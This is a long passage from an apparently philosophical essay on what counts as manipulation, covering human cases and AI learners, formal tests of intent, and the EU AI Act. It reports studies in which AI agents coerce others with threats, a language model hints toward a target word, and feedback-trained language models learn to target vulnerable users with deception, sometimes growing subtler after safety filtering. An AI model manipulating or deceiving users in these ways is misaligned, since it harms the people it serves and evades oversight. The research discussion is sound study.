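Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, offers a way to bring pressure and trickery together. He argues that manipulative pressure succeeds only when the target acts akratically, or against their own judgement of what is best. His 2025 book, *Manipulation*, develops this into the Mistake Account, which holds that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state in cases of trickery, and an akratic choice in cases of pressure.

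In the holiday example, if Irving's sulking would really make a holiday with her friends worth 5 less to Tonya, she is right to give in, and Noggle's account does not count the threat as manipulative pressure. But suppose the sulking would make it worth only 2 less. The holiday would still be worth 8, which is more than 7, and Tonya knows it. If she gives in anyway because the prospect of a scene that evening weighs on her more than it should, Irving has exploited a weakness in how she decides.

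Cohen replies with cases in which pressure seems manipulative although nobody makes a mistake. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, you and your partner are discussing a family camping trip that you don't want to go on. Your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You judge, correctly, that going is now better than disappointing them.

In another of Cohen's cases, a friend who finds all decisions difficult is wavering between two options, although one is clearly better by her own standards. You know she will choose it eventually, but the option may disappear first, so you hurry and irritate her until she shouts that she'll take it. She makes the right choice under manipulative pressure. Cohen also argues that it can be a virtue to give way to others more readily than a strict weighing of the drawbacks would justify, since other people often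 see things we miss.

Noggle could insist that the camping trip is not manipulation because the partner only changed the options, but he would then have to reject a judgement that many people find natural. The encyclopedia leaves open whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing, and the dispute continues. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, introduces an exchange between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with comments from four other philosophers planned for March 2027.

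Even if Noggle is right, his account does not fully support the learning-process criterion. When Tonya gives in against her better judgement, Irving has interfered with how she reached one decision, but her beliefs, settled preferences and way of learning may all be unchanged afterwards. To cover her case, the criterion would have to include failures of will as well as influence on learning.

### Adding harm to the criterion

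Another way to exempt good teaching is to require that manipulation leaves its target worse off. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) studies programs that must learn what the people they assist want. In an informal summary under the same title, Ward (2022) defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence another agent's action in a way that lowers that agent's utility. If the influence makes the other agent better off, the incentive is a cooperation incentive.

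Their example is a game about vaccines with two teams, M and T, each consisting of a person and an AI assistant. There are two types of vaccine, and each person has a number θ between 0 and 1 that represents how much they favour type 1. If the assistants make N₁ vaccines of type 1 and N₂ of type 2, a team's payoff is

θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

First, each person states which type they prefer. The assistants don't know θ and have to infer what they can from these statements. They then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. M's assistant can also threaten to destroy all the vaccines. Suppose θ is 0.8 for M and 0.2 for T:

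| Vaccines made | M's payoff | T's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of type 1 | 72 | 18 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 of type 2 | 18 | 72 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If honest statements would lead to 50 of each, M can gain 22 by keeping T's assistant from learning what T's person wants. M's assistant threatens to destroy everything unless T's person withholds an honest answer. T's person does best to comply, because T then gets 18 instead of 0, but this is 32 less than T would have had without the threat.

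Ward and colleagues propose to remove this incentive by having assistants assume that people want similar things. M's assistant assumes that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. If the two people then say they prefer different types, one value must be above 1/2 and the other below it, so both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9. Making 90 of one type would then give either team less than 90 × 5/9 = 50, so making 50 of each is better for both. M's assistant can now use T's honest answer to get a better result than it would by making a threat.

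The assumption may be false, as it is with the values in the table. Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's summary, called the solution temporary at best, because once M's assistant has learned all it can about M's wishes, it no longer needs honest answers from T. Ward acknowledged the problem and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the assumption.

Ward's condition is too broad to define manipulation unless it restricts the means of influence. It would include a threat to destroy the vaccines, which is coercion in Raz's terms, and, in Ward's informal version, M's assistant silencing the other person with poison. The natural fix is to call influence manipulative if it both acts on how the target learns and leaves the target worse off. In the vaccine game, M's assistant would then be coercing T's person and manipulating T's assistant, which learns the wrong thing as a result.

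This combined criterion sorts many of the earlier cases well. The rival's student loses good rocks, while the geologist's student gains from what he learned. The language-model learner that Garcia Segura and colleagues studied lost from meeting the exploitative shaper and gained from meeting the cooperative one, so only the exploitative shaper manipulated it. Whether the fairness-seeking adversary in the trust game manipulated anyone depends on what the investors would have earned with a different trustee.

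Truthful teaching can make people worse off. A doctor who honestly tells a patient that they have an incurable disease changes the patient's beliefs and may ruin their last good months. The doctor may have been tactless, or wrong to speak at all, but it would be odd to say she manipulated the patient.

It can also be hard to establish that the target is worse off, since this depends on what the target wants. Ward proves that if a manipulator can produce any behaviour it likes in a target, and does so regardless of what the target wants, an observer can learn nothing about the target's wants from its behaviour. Ward adds that the problem can arise even without manipulation, if the observer can't tell whether manipulation has occurred. If a shaper could have made any learner look contented, a learner's apparent contentment is poor evidence that it benefited.

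### Manipulation for the target's own good

The main objection to the harm condition is that people can manipulate others for their own good. Cohen describes a parent whose small daughter refuses to change out of her pyjamas. The parent tells her that if she dressed faster than a grown-up, it would show that she is now a grown-up too. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her career options and her ability to reflect on her own life. In both cases the target may be better off, so the combined criterion would not count the influence as manipulative.

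Another case makes it harder to believe that the influence in these examples only resembles manipulation. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning. The encyclopedia suggests that he may be justified overall, but that it would still have been better to help her without manipulating her. If benefiting Tonya meant that Irving hadn't manipulated her, it would be hard to explain why his method is regrettable. According to the philosopher Massimo Renzo, it is regrettable because Irving makes Tonya's success his own goal and imposes it on her, instead of treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her own goals.

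The debate about nudges raises the same issue. Defenders of nudges often argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it might as well put salad there. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes, to make him late for the interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, a cafeteria's need for some layout doesn't show that choosing one to steer customers is innocent. People who object to nudges usually know that nudges are meant to help, and the harm condition would rule out their objection by definition whenever a nudge succeeded.

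A weaker version of the condition works better. Barnhill defines manipulation partly as influence that makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are *typically* not in their self-interest, or are likely not to be in the circumstances. A similar condition for the learning-process criterion, which also allows exceptions, would count influence on learning as manipulative if it belongs to a kind that usually leaves learners worse off. Using guilt to control a friend could then be manipulative even when it keeps her away from an abuser, and telling patients the truth would not be manipulative even when it hurts them.

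But the answer now depends on how we describe the kind of influence. Irving's tactic can accurately be described both as controlling a friend through guilt, which usually harms her, and as helping a friend keep to a decision she made for good reasons, which usually doesn't. Similarly, a teacher's choice of rocks can be described as showing a student two correctly labelled examples, which is usually helpful, or as leaving out the rocks that would correct his mistake, which usually isn't. To choose between these descriptions, we need a view about which features of an influence matter, which the criterion was supposed to provide.

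## Whether manipulation requires intent

Most people would say that the rival geologist manipulated her student, but that a teacher who showed him the same two rocks in good faith did not. This suggests narrowing the learning-process criterion so that influence on learning is manipulative only if the shaper intends it. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent and, if it does, what the manipulator has to intend.

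### How much a manipulator has to intend

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, described earlier, requires influence to be both intentional and covert. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, express a similar idea in formal logic. In their definition, a manipulator deliberately uses another agent as a means to an end while making sure to hide this from them. Let Eφ mean that an agent's actions lead to φ, side effects included, let Dφ mean that the agent brings φ about deliberately, and let Kφ mean that the agent knows φ. One form of manipulation of agent j by agent i is then:

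Dᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼDᵢEⱼφ)

In this logic, agent i manipulates agent j when i deliberately brings it about that j does φ and j doesn't know that i did so deliberately. The logic has separate symbols for bringing something about (E) and deliberately bringing it about (D) because actions have side effects. If a man crashes his car to collect the insurance and a bystander dies, he caused the death but did not deliberately bring it about. Agents in this logic always know what they are deliberately bringing about, so they cannot manipulate unwittingly.

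In Leturc and Bonnet's example, a seller builds a customer's trust in order to sell him something. The customer can't tell whether the seller is steering him or just being helpful, so this is manipulation. If the customer realizes the seller is steering him and buys anyway, their formulas classify the sale as coercion, which seems wrong. Their formula for coercion requires the target to know about the influence but doesn't require a threat.

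On Noggle's 1996 account, manipulating someone requires intending to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers ideal for them. The rival fits this description well, since she wanted her student to believe in a cut-off she knew was wrong.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that on this account, whether someone is manipulating depends on their own ideals, however warped. He imagines a racist school principal who thinks a student from an oppressed group ought to be afraid, and who speaks to her condescendingly to frighten her. Because the principal believes he is bringing her closer to her ideal state, he doesn't count as manipulating her. Werner also imagines Egon, who believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves Egon, and so never counts as manipulating anyone while pursuing his own interests.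 When a moment of weakness leads Egon to treat someone honestly, against his own values, his honesty counts as manipulation. On this account, people are less manipulative the more self-centred their view of others is, and Werner thinks we would expect the opposite.

The account also fits programs poorly. M-FOS is designed to maximise a payoff and has no view about what a learner should believe or want, so it has no ideal to lead the learner away from.

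The philosopher Marcia Baron has a weaker requirement, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* as an intention to achieve some aim, together with recklessness about how. A man who sulks until his partner cancels her plans can meet this requirement without ever thinking of sulking as a tactic, if he wants her to stay at home and doesn't care how he gets her to.

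Michael Klenk goes further in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation is a kind of negligence. The manipulator's method may reveal reasons to the other person, but that is not why the manipulator chose it. Klenk's test is whether the influencer would have switched methods if the chosen one had not revealed reasons. Someone who is persuading would have switched, and a manipulator who uses good arguments does so only because they work. Klenk adds a second condition, that whatever method the influencer chose would have revealed reasons.

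Klenk's test separates the two geologists, which the learning-process criterion could not do. The honest geologist would have looked for other rocks if hers had not shown where the cut-off was, while the rival chose rocks because they hid it. The test also explains how people can manipulate without meaning to, since people who sulk or use charm often want something too much to care how they get it.

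However, the test also counts as manipulation some influence that leaves people better informed. One of Klenk's manipulators is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. The voters have learned something true, for good reasons. Many people would call the politician insincere but would hesitate to say she manipulated anyone.

Klenk's test is too broad when applied to programs. A shaper trained only on its payoff would keep any method that increased that payoff, whether or not the method revealed reasons to the learner. The test would therefore count all influence by such shapers as manipulative, including the influence of the language-model shaper that led its co-player into mutual cooperation. Klenk is writing about people, who can care whether their influence reveals reasons to others.

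### Definitions that leave intent out

Researchers who study AI systems have a practical motive for avoiding intent, which is that nobody agrees on how to find it in a program. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, propose a definition without it. On their account, a program that communicates in language manipulates a person if the person responds to its output in a way that benefits the program, and does so for at least one of these reasons:

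- the output bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion;
- the person was under pressure, because the program would impose a cost if they didn't do as it said.

Kenton and colleagues use benefit for much of what other definitions use intent to establish. If a chatbot makes a false statement and gains nothing from it, they treat the statement as an error. They want to know about a false statement if the resulting behaviour scores well on the objective that the chatbot was trained to pursue, because the training may have encouraged it. Developers can usually check this because they wrote the objective. The third item on the list also covers emotional blackmail, which the learning-process criterion has trouble covering.

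Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broad. It may include a story that plays on emotions, or a joke that depends on the listener briefly believing something false. They accept this because they would rather include harmless cases than miss harmful ones. That is reasonable for a developer screening a product, but it makes the definition less useful for deciding whether a particular program has manipulated someone.

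An agent can also benefit from an influence by luck. Suppose the café owner gives away pastries on Mondays just because they would otherwise go stale, and a customer wrongly concludes that this will continue and gets into the habit of coming. The owner gains from his false expectation without having tried to produce it.

Carroll and colleagues do not offer a single definition. They describe four features, or axes, that a definition could use:

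| Axis | What it asks about the system |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Would influencing people have increased its reward during training? |
| Intent | Can we understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective? |
| Covertness | How far are people unaware of how it is trying to change them? |
| Harm | Does the influence leave people worse off? |

An incentive here is something in the system's training that favours influencing people, not the reward a learner gets from an option. The first two axes don't always occur together. A system may never discover a behaviour that its training would have rewarded, and a system with random initial settings could, with a tiny probability, behave manipulatively before any training.

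Carroll and colleagues found intent awkward to include in a definition of manipulation, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it or how much of it is enough. But leaving it out was also awkward. A system that tries actions at random early in training might happen to influence someone in a way that is covert, harmful and rewarded, which meets the other three conditions. Yet the influence looks like an accident, and the system may never do it again.

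Some researchers have suggested treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would include a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn the most. Such a program is meant to change what pupils believe, and a pupil can ask for it.

### A formal test of intent

Defining intent for a program may be easier than it sounds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone who acts in order to bring about an outcome would not have acted that way if the act had made no difference to the outcome. In simplified form, their test has four steps:

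1. Take the act that the agent chose and an alternative that it could have chosen.
2. Work out what the outcome in question would be after the chosen act.
3. Hold the outcome at that value and calculate how well the agent would do with the alternative.
4. If the alternative is now at least as good for the agent as the chosen act, the agent chose the act for its effect on that outcome.

The trust game gives a simple example. Suppose an investor sends 4 of their 20 units, so the trustee receives 12. The trustee repays 9 and keeps 3. There is one more round, in which the trustee plans to repay nothing. It expects the investor to send 16 units after a generous repayment and none after a refusal:

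| Trustee's choice | Kept this round | Next investment | Received next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay 9 | 3 | 16 | 48 | 51 |
| Keep all 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Keep all 12, with the next investment held at 16 | 12 | 16 | 48 | 60 |

Repaying is much better for the trustee than keeping everything, but only because of how the investor will respond. If the next investment were guaranteed to be 16, keeping all 12 would be better by 9, so the trustee repaid in order to influence that investment. Repaying also pleases the investor. But if the investor were guaranteed to be pleased and the next investment still fell to 0, keeping everything would yield only 12, which is still worse than repaying, so pleasing the investor was a side effect.

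The test also counts the means to an end as intended. In this example, the repayment affects the next investment only by raising what the investor expects to get back. If that expectation were guaranteed, the investment would be too, and the trustee would again do better by keeping everything. The trustee therefore intended to change the investor's beliefs, one of the targets of the learning-process criterion.

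### Refinements to the test

Agents often have more than one reason for what they do. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Under the simple test, he therefore intended neither death. Under the full definition, an agent intends the outcomes in the smallest set that would remove his reason to act if they were all guaranteed. Louis's set contains both deaths, so he intended each of them.

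Which outcomes count as intended can also depend on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he took it for the money and to impress her. But compared with another job at the same salary that everyone expected him to take, he chose this one only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the set of alternatives open and suggest that it should often include what people would normally expect the agent to do.

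Their definition applies to a single agent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to games, where an act's effect depends on the other players' policies. In this version, an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome if it acted to affect the variable in question, the outcome was possible given the act, and no other possible value of that variable would have been better for the agent. The last condition prevents the definition from implying that a surgeon intended a patient's death when a risky operation failed.

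The third condition is too strict, though. Suppose that if the trustee in the trust game repays 9 units, the investor is equally likely to send 16 or 20 in response, and that if the trustee refuses, the investor sends nothing. If the investor sends 16, the condition implies that the trustee did not intend this, because 20 would have been better. But the trustee repaid so that the investor would send money rather than nothing, and the investor did.

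Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) correct this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome in the circumstances where guaranteeing it would help to remove the agent's reason to act. The trustee therefore intends to get 16 in one case and 20 in the other. In their example, an app earns its reward when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the app, though the app can't cause it. Under the older definition, the app intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep, whereas under the new one it intends this only when its choice of content makes the difference.

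These calculations require knowing the agent's goals and beliefs, which are hard to know for people and for most large models. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy, whatever the experimenter changes, and switches policies only when it gains by switching.

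They illustrate this with a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the right-hand end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although its designers wanted it to be. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course, so it passed the test.

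Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked for breakfast ideas, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

Another of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably alerted the model to what the text was about, but a naive reading of the test would conclude that GPT-4 had translated the instructions *in order to* teach the user. Telling a model that an outcome is already guaranteed also gives it new information, and the model may be reacting to that.

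### Which shapers intend their influence

When a shaper has an explicit term for the other agent's learning, as LOLA does, we can tell from its formula whether the influence is intentional. In the two-number game from earlier, the shaper chose x = 0.5 and the learner settled at y = 0.5, which gave the shaper a payoff of 0.375. If y were guaranteed to stay at 0.5, the shaper could set x to 0 and get 0.5. It therefore chose x = 0.5 for its effect on the learner.

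LOLA would make the same calculation even if the other agent had stopped learning. Whether it would then intend to influence the other agent's learning depends on whose model of the situation we use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the agent's own beliefs, so LOLA is still trying to influence a learner. Hammond and colleagues use a description of the game shared by all the players, which contains no learning for LOLA to influence.

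M-FOS has no such term, because its training rewards only its total payoff over many episodes. But it cooperates early on, and each time it does, it gets 1 point less than it would by defecting. If the learner's later behaviour were guaranteed, giving up these points would no longer increase M-FOS's total payoff. M-FOS therefore passes the test, assuming it would then stop cooperating.

Whether the program would stop making early concessions if the learner no longer responded to them depends on what we count as the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler, so it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have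 built it differently had they known about the cooler. Similarly, a program's policy is usually fixed after training, so the program would keep making the concessions, but it would probably stop if it were retrained against a learner that didn't respond to them. On this view, the intent belongs to the training process and the policy together.

An experimenter could test this by training one shaper against a learner that responds to it and another against a recording of that learner's moves.

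Naive learners also influence each other, but by accident. When two of them play the prisoner's dilemma, each one's drift toward defection helps teach the other to defect, though neither takes this into account. If the other player's later moves were guaranteed, defecting would still score 1 more than cooperating, so both agents would behave just as they did. By this test, neither intended to influence the other's learning. Requiring intent is an improvement here, because under the original criterion the two agents manipulated each other into an outcome that was bad for both.

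A naive learner can still intend to influence what another agent *does*. The small model that Piche and colleagues trained lied about whose hand was stronger, and its lies benefited it only when the larger model believed them and gave up coins. It would have had no reason to lie if the coins had been guaranteed.

### Honest agents pass the test too

Suppose a trustee says at the start that it will always repay half, and keeps its word. It receives 12 and repays 6. Assuming it cares only about money, it would be 6 better off keeping all 12 if the investor's later payments were guaranteed. It repays to influence the investor, as the exploitative trustee does, but the investor's expectations are accurate and both of them gain. A trustee that repaid only because it thought it owed the money would not meet the test, since it would repay whatever the investor did later.

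Most teachers also meet the intent requirement. The geologist intends to influence what her student learns, since she wouldn't need to show him any rocks if he were guaranteed to learn the right cut-off. The app that Ward and colleagues describe intends its user to keep watching, whether it matches their tastes or shows them addictive content. Requiring intent therefore stops the learning-process criterion from counting accidental influence as manipulation, but doesn't stop it from counting teaching and honest dealing.

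The test works better when applied to a more specific outcome, such as the investor expecting a repayment that will never come. The exploitative trustee depends on this false expectation and intends to produce it, while the honest trustee never produces it. This separates the two trustees, and also the two geologists, in the way most people would. But the difference is now an intention to mislead, so an account of what misleading someone involves has to explain most of what the criterion was supposed to explain. A condition about misleading would also leave out pressure, since Irving can intend Tonya to give in without wanting her to believe anything false.

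### Manipulation that nobody designed

Intent-based definitions could also miss some of the cases that worry people most. Developers often train chatbots on user approval, such as a thumbs-up. Carroll and colleagues point out that this training rewards any method that wins approval. A confident tone, for example, may earn good ratings for wrong answers.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) provided early experimental evidence of this. The researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or deceptive replies. The models reliably learned to give such replies. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving acceptably with everyone else. Further safety training and using another language model to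 filter out bad replies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The researchers set out to see whether this would happen, but they didn't tell the models to manipulate anyone or teach them how, so the instructions contained no intent to manipulate. Yet the models used the tactic on the users it worked on and held back with the rest, unlike the accidents that Carroll and colleagues describe, in which a system stumbles on a tactic once. This suggests that the models would have given it up if it had stopped earning approval, at least with further training. The main limitation is that the users were simulated, so the results show what this kind of training can teach a model, but are weaker evidence of how often real people would fall for it.

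Responsibility is even more spread out when a company repeatedly updates a product. Carroll and colleagues describe recommendation systems that are each optimised only for the next click, not for changing a user's tastes over several months. But if the company keeps retraining and adjusting them, and retains the versions that raise its profits, it may end up with a system that does change users' tastes. Applying the test to any one version reveals no intent to influence what users later want. The selection process might pass the test, since the company could have kept a different version if users' later behaviour had been guaranteed. But nobody at the company would need to know why the successful versions worked, which is close to Baron's idea of pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means.

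Carroll and colleagues insist that describing a system as having intent doesn't excuse its designers, who remain responsible for making it safe.

### Objective and effect in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have had to decide how to treat influence when nobody can prove intent. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, examine the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That version bans systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, if materially distorting people's behaviour is either the aim or the result. The wording of both conditions is almost the same in the Act that became law in 2024.

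A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone aimed to distort behaviour, because the effect is enough. But the word "purposefully" means that purpose still matters for the technique. If a chatbot has learned to target vulnerable users without anyone wanting it to, it may have the prohibited effect, and any dispute would be about whether its technique was purposeful.

Franklin and colleagues suggest interpreting "purposefully" in terms of how the system behaves. Drawing on Carroll and colleagues, they would look for a system that gains reward from influencing people, aims at an outcome through a particular action, and does so in ways people are mostly unaware of. On this reading, the purpose can be the system's own, so a company could not escape the ban by showing that nobody there had planned the manipulation.

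Even so, the ban is much narrower than the learning-process criterion. In the Parliament's version, the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The ban also refers only to behaviour. Franklin and colleagues want it to cover preferences too, because a system could change what people want long before their behaviour changes.

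Intent requirements also vary in other areas of law. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent either, although courts still treat it as important evidence.

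## Whether manipulation bypasses rational agency

The rival geologist intended to mislead her student, which is one way of interfering with someone's reasoning. The dominant definition of manipulation in philosophy is broader and covers any influence that bypasses or subverts rational agency. For Gorin, rational agency includes the capacity to adjust beliefs and values to new information. Such adjustment is a kind of learning, so this definition might offer a principled way to narrow the learning-process criterion. Influencing an agent's learning would count as manipulation only if it bypassed or subverted the agent's reasoning. How well this works depends on what "bypass" means.

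### Influence without deliberation

Taken literally, bypassing someone's reasoning means changing what they do without engaging their reasoning at all. Gorin borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean who wants an academic named Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They remove the values that held her back and give her those of an industrious scholar. Subliminal advertising would be similar if a message too brief to notice could make people buy a drink. So would hypnosis and conditioning, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate how well these techniques work.

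This reading leaves out most manipulation. The encyclopedia lists ten everyday tactics, including nagging, guilt trips and gaslighting, and none of them shuts out the target's reasoning completely. Some manipulation depends on that reasoning. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate who quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives, although he is very sceptical that God exists. The voters want a candidate who shares their faith, take the quotations as evidence that he does, and draw the conclusion he hoped for. The quotations would be useless if the voters couldn't make that inference.

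Literal bypassing isn't sufficient for manipulation either. Parents may speak a second language at home so that their toddler will pick it up. They deliberately change what she learns without engaging her reasoning, and hardly anyone would say they manipulate her.

### Influence that the target does not notice

On a weaker reading, influence bypasses reasoning when the target does not consciously notice it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as covert influence fits this reading. It covers both framing effects and the hidden rewards in the bandit experiments.

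Guilt trips are the usual counterexample. A mother tells her grown-up son to go out and enjoy himself, then adds with a sigh that she is used to evenings alone. He knows what she is doing and stays home anyway. Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* describes a harsher case. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. After a stressful event, she starts drinking again and loses the promotion.

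A defender of the covert view could say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This fits another of Gorin's examples, in which an employee with a poor performance review praises his boss's work. The praise is sincere and she has heard it before, but he would have said the same if he thought her work was terrible. He deceives her only about why he is saying it. But the colleague who encourages the relapse hides nothing, and neither does a teenager who nags for a new phone. Gregory Whitfield suggests that manipulators need only be able to plausibly deny their intentions, but according to the encyclopedia, nagging probably doesn't depend even on that.

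### Influence that is not rational

On a third reading, an influence bypasses reason if it brings something non-rational into the target's deliberation, even if the target notices the influence and deliberates about it. Raz's remark that manipulation perverts how a person reaches decisions fits this reading.

A lot of harmless influence is non-rational, which is a difficulty for the view that manipulation is influence that bypasses rational agency. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may put a smoker off smoking without giving him any new information. Appealing to the Golden Rule means inviting someone to imagine being treated the same way, which often works through feeling more than through facts. The encyclopedia also mentions dressing up for a job interview, which candidates do to make an impression even though one good suit is very weak evidence of what they are usually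 like.

We could reply that emotions can be rational. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so a picture that frightens a smoker may help him respond to a reason he already had. This is plausible, and it explains why the health warnings need not be manipulative. But we then need a way to distinguish rational emotional appeals from manipulative ones, and the idea of bypassing reason was meant to provide one.

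### Interfering with how people respond to reasons

More recent accounts describe manipulation as damaging rational agency rather than bypassing it. According to Jason Hanna, at least some kinds of manipulation involve intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo (2025) thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. In Renzo's view, the manipulator needs the target's reasoning to keep working because the plan depends on it.

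These accounts improve on the earlier readings. They don't classify the health warning as manipulative, because it helps smokers respond to a good reason, but they do classify the sceptical candidate as manipulative if his voters end up supporting him for a bad reason. It isn't clear which reasons count, however, and Gorin tests two possibilities.

One interpretation of the claim that manipulation bypasses rational agency is that it stops people from acting well by their own beliefs and values. Gorin's example is a doctor whose 90-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment. The doctor has already decided not to provide it. To avoid a quarrel, he tells her the treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate, and she decides it is too risky. Given how much she values staying alive, she should have wanted the treatment, so the framing worked against her aims. But a doctor could use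 the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that her considered judgement supports. Gorin thinks this is still manipulation, though not wrong.

Gorin also describes Jacques, who believes that life would be meaningless and not worth continuing if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism. Jacques reflects on them, is convinced, and takes his own life. James exploited no bias, and Jacques acted consistently with everything he believed.

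Alternatively, the reasons that matter may be the ones people really have, whatever they believe. Jacques had no good reason to die, so on this view James led him away from his reasons. Gorin offers a counterexample in which someone plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. He spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments to earn her trust, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If she later found his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her, although everything he told her was true and she was right to believe it. The profit-seeking trustee in the trust game used a similar tactic by repaying generously in the early rounds.

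Gorin concludes that manipulation doesn't have to bypass or subvert anyone's reasoning. In the draft, he proposes instead that manipulative influence "fails to track reasons". Someone trying to persuade a friend will normally stop if they notice a flaw in their argument, even if the friend hasn't spotted it, but a manipulator has no such motive. If the friend ends up with a well-founded belief, that is partly luck, because the manipulator would have been just as happy to produce a badly founded one.

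This is close to Klenk's view that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons. It has the same weakness as a way of narrowing the learning-process criterion, since it depends on the influencer's motives and so could classify two identical lessons differently. It accounts for the diary case well but explains little about what happened to the friend's reasoning, which was working perfectly.

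### Trickery and the standard of fault

Other definitions describe manipulation as trickery. A liar tricks someone into a false belief, and on these accounts a manipulator may also trick someone into a faulty desire or emotion. Noggle's 1996 account and Barnhill's definition, both described earlier, take this view. Claudia Mills similarly says that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Iago fits all three definitions because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and a jealous rage. A guilt trip also fits if it makes the son feel guiltier than he should.

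Trickery accounts can even cover some influence that the target sees through. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan 2023), which defends such an account, gives the example of Megan, who flirts with a shop assistant because she wants more attention from her partner, Darcy. Darcy knows she is doing it only to make him jealous, but he feels jealous anyway. His jealousy doesn't fit his beliefs, which are accurate.

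Klenk objects that these accounts mistake a side effect of manipulation for its aim. A salesman who exaggerates usually wants to sell the car, and would be just as pleased if the customer bought it for good reasons.

Trickery accounts also need a standard for what counts as faulty, and their defenders disagree about what it should be. Suppose an astrologer sincerely believes in horoscopes and uses one to persuade a client to turn down a job. Noggle and Mills use the influencer's own standard, so the astrologer doesn't manipulate the client. Hanna prefers an objective standard, by which the astrologer does, because the horoscope is a bad reason whatever the astrologer thinks of it. The results are reversed for a salesman who thinks a vaccine is useless and praises it only for the commission, if the vaccine in fact works, because he is trying to give people a true belief that he considers false.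 Barnhill suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

Werner's example of the racist school principal, described earlier, counts against using the influencer's standard. The problem with an objective standard is that somebody has to apply it. The encyclopedia reports a complaint by Sarah Skwire about *Phishing for Phools*, a book on manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Skwire thinks they are too quick to infer manipulation from purchases they consider irrational, and that this shows contempt for the choices of people poorer than themselves. Jacques's case counts against using the target's own standard, because he acted exactly as his own beliefs required.

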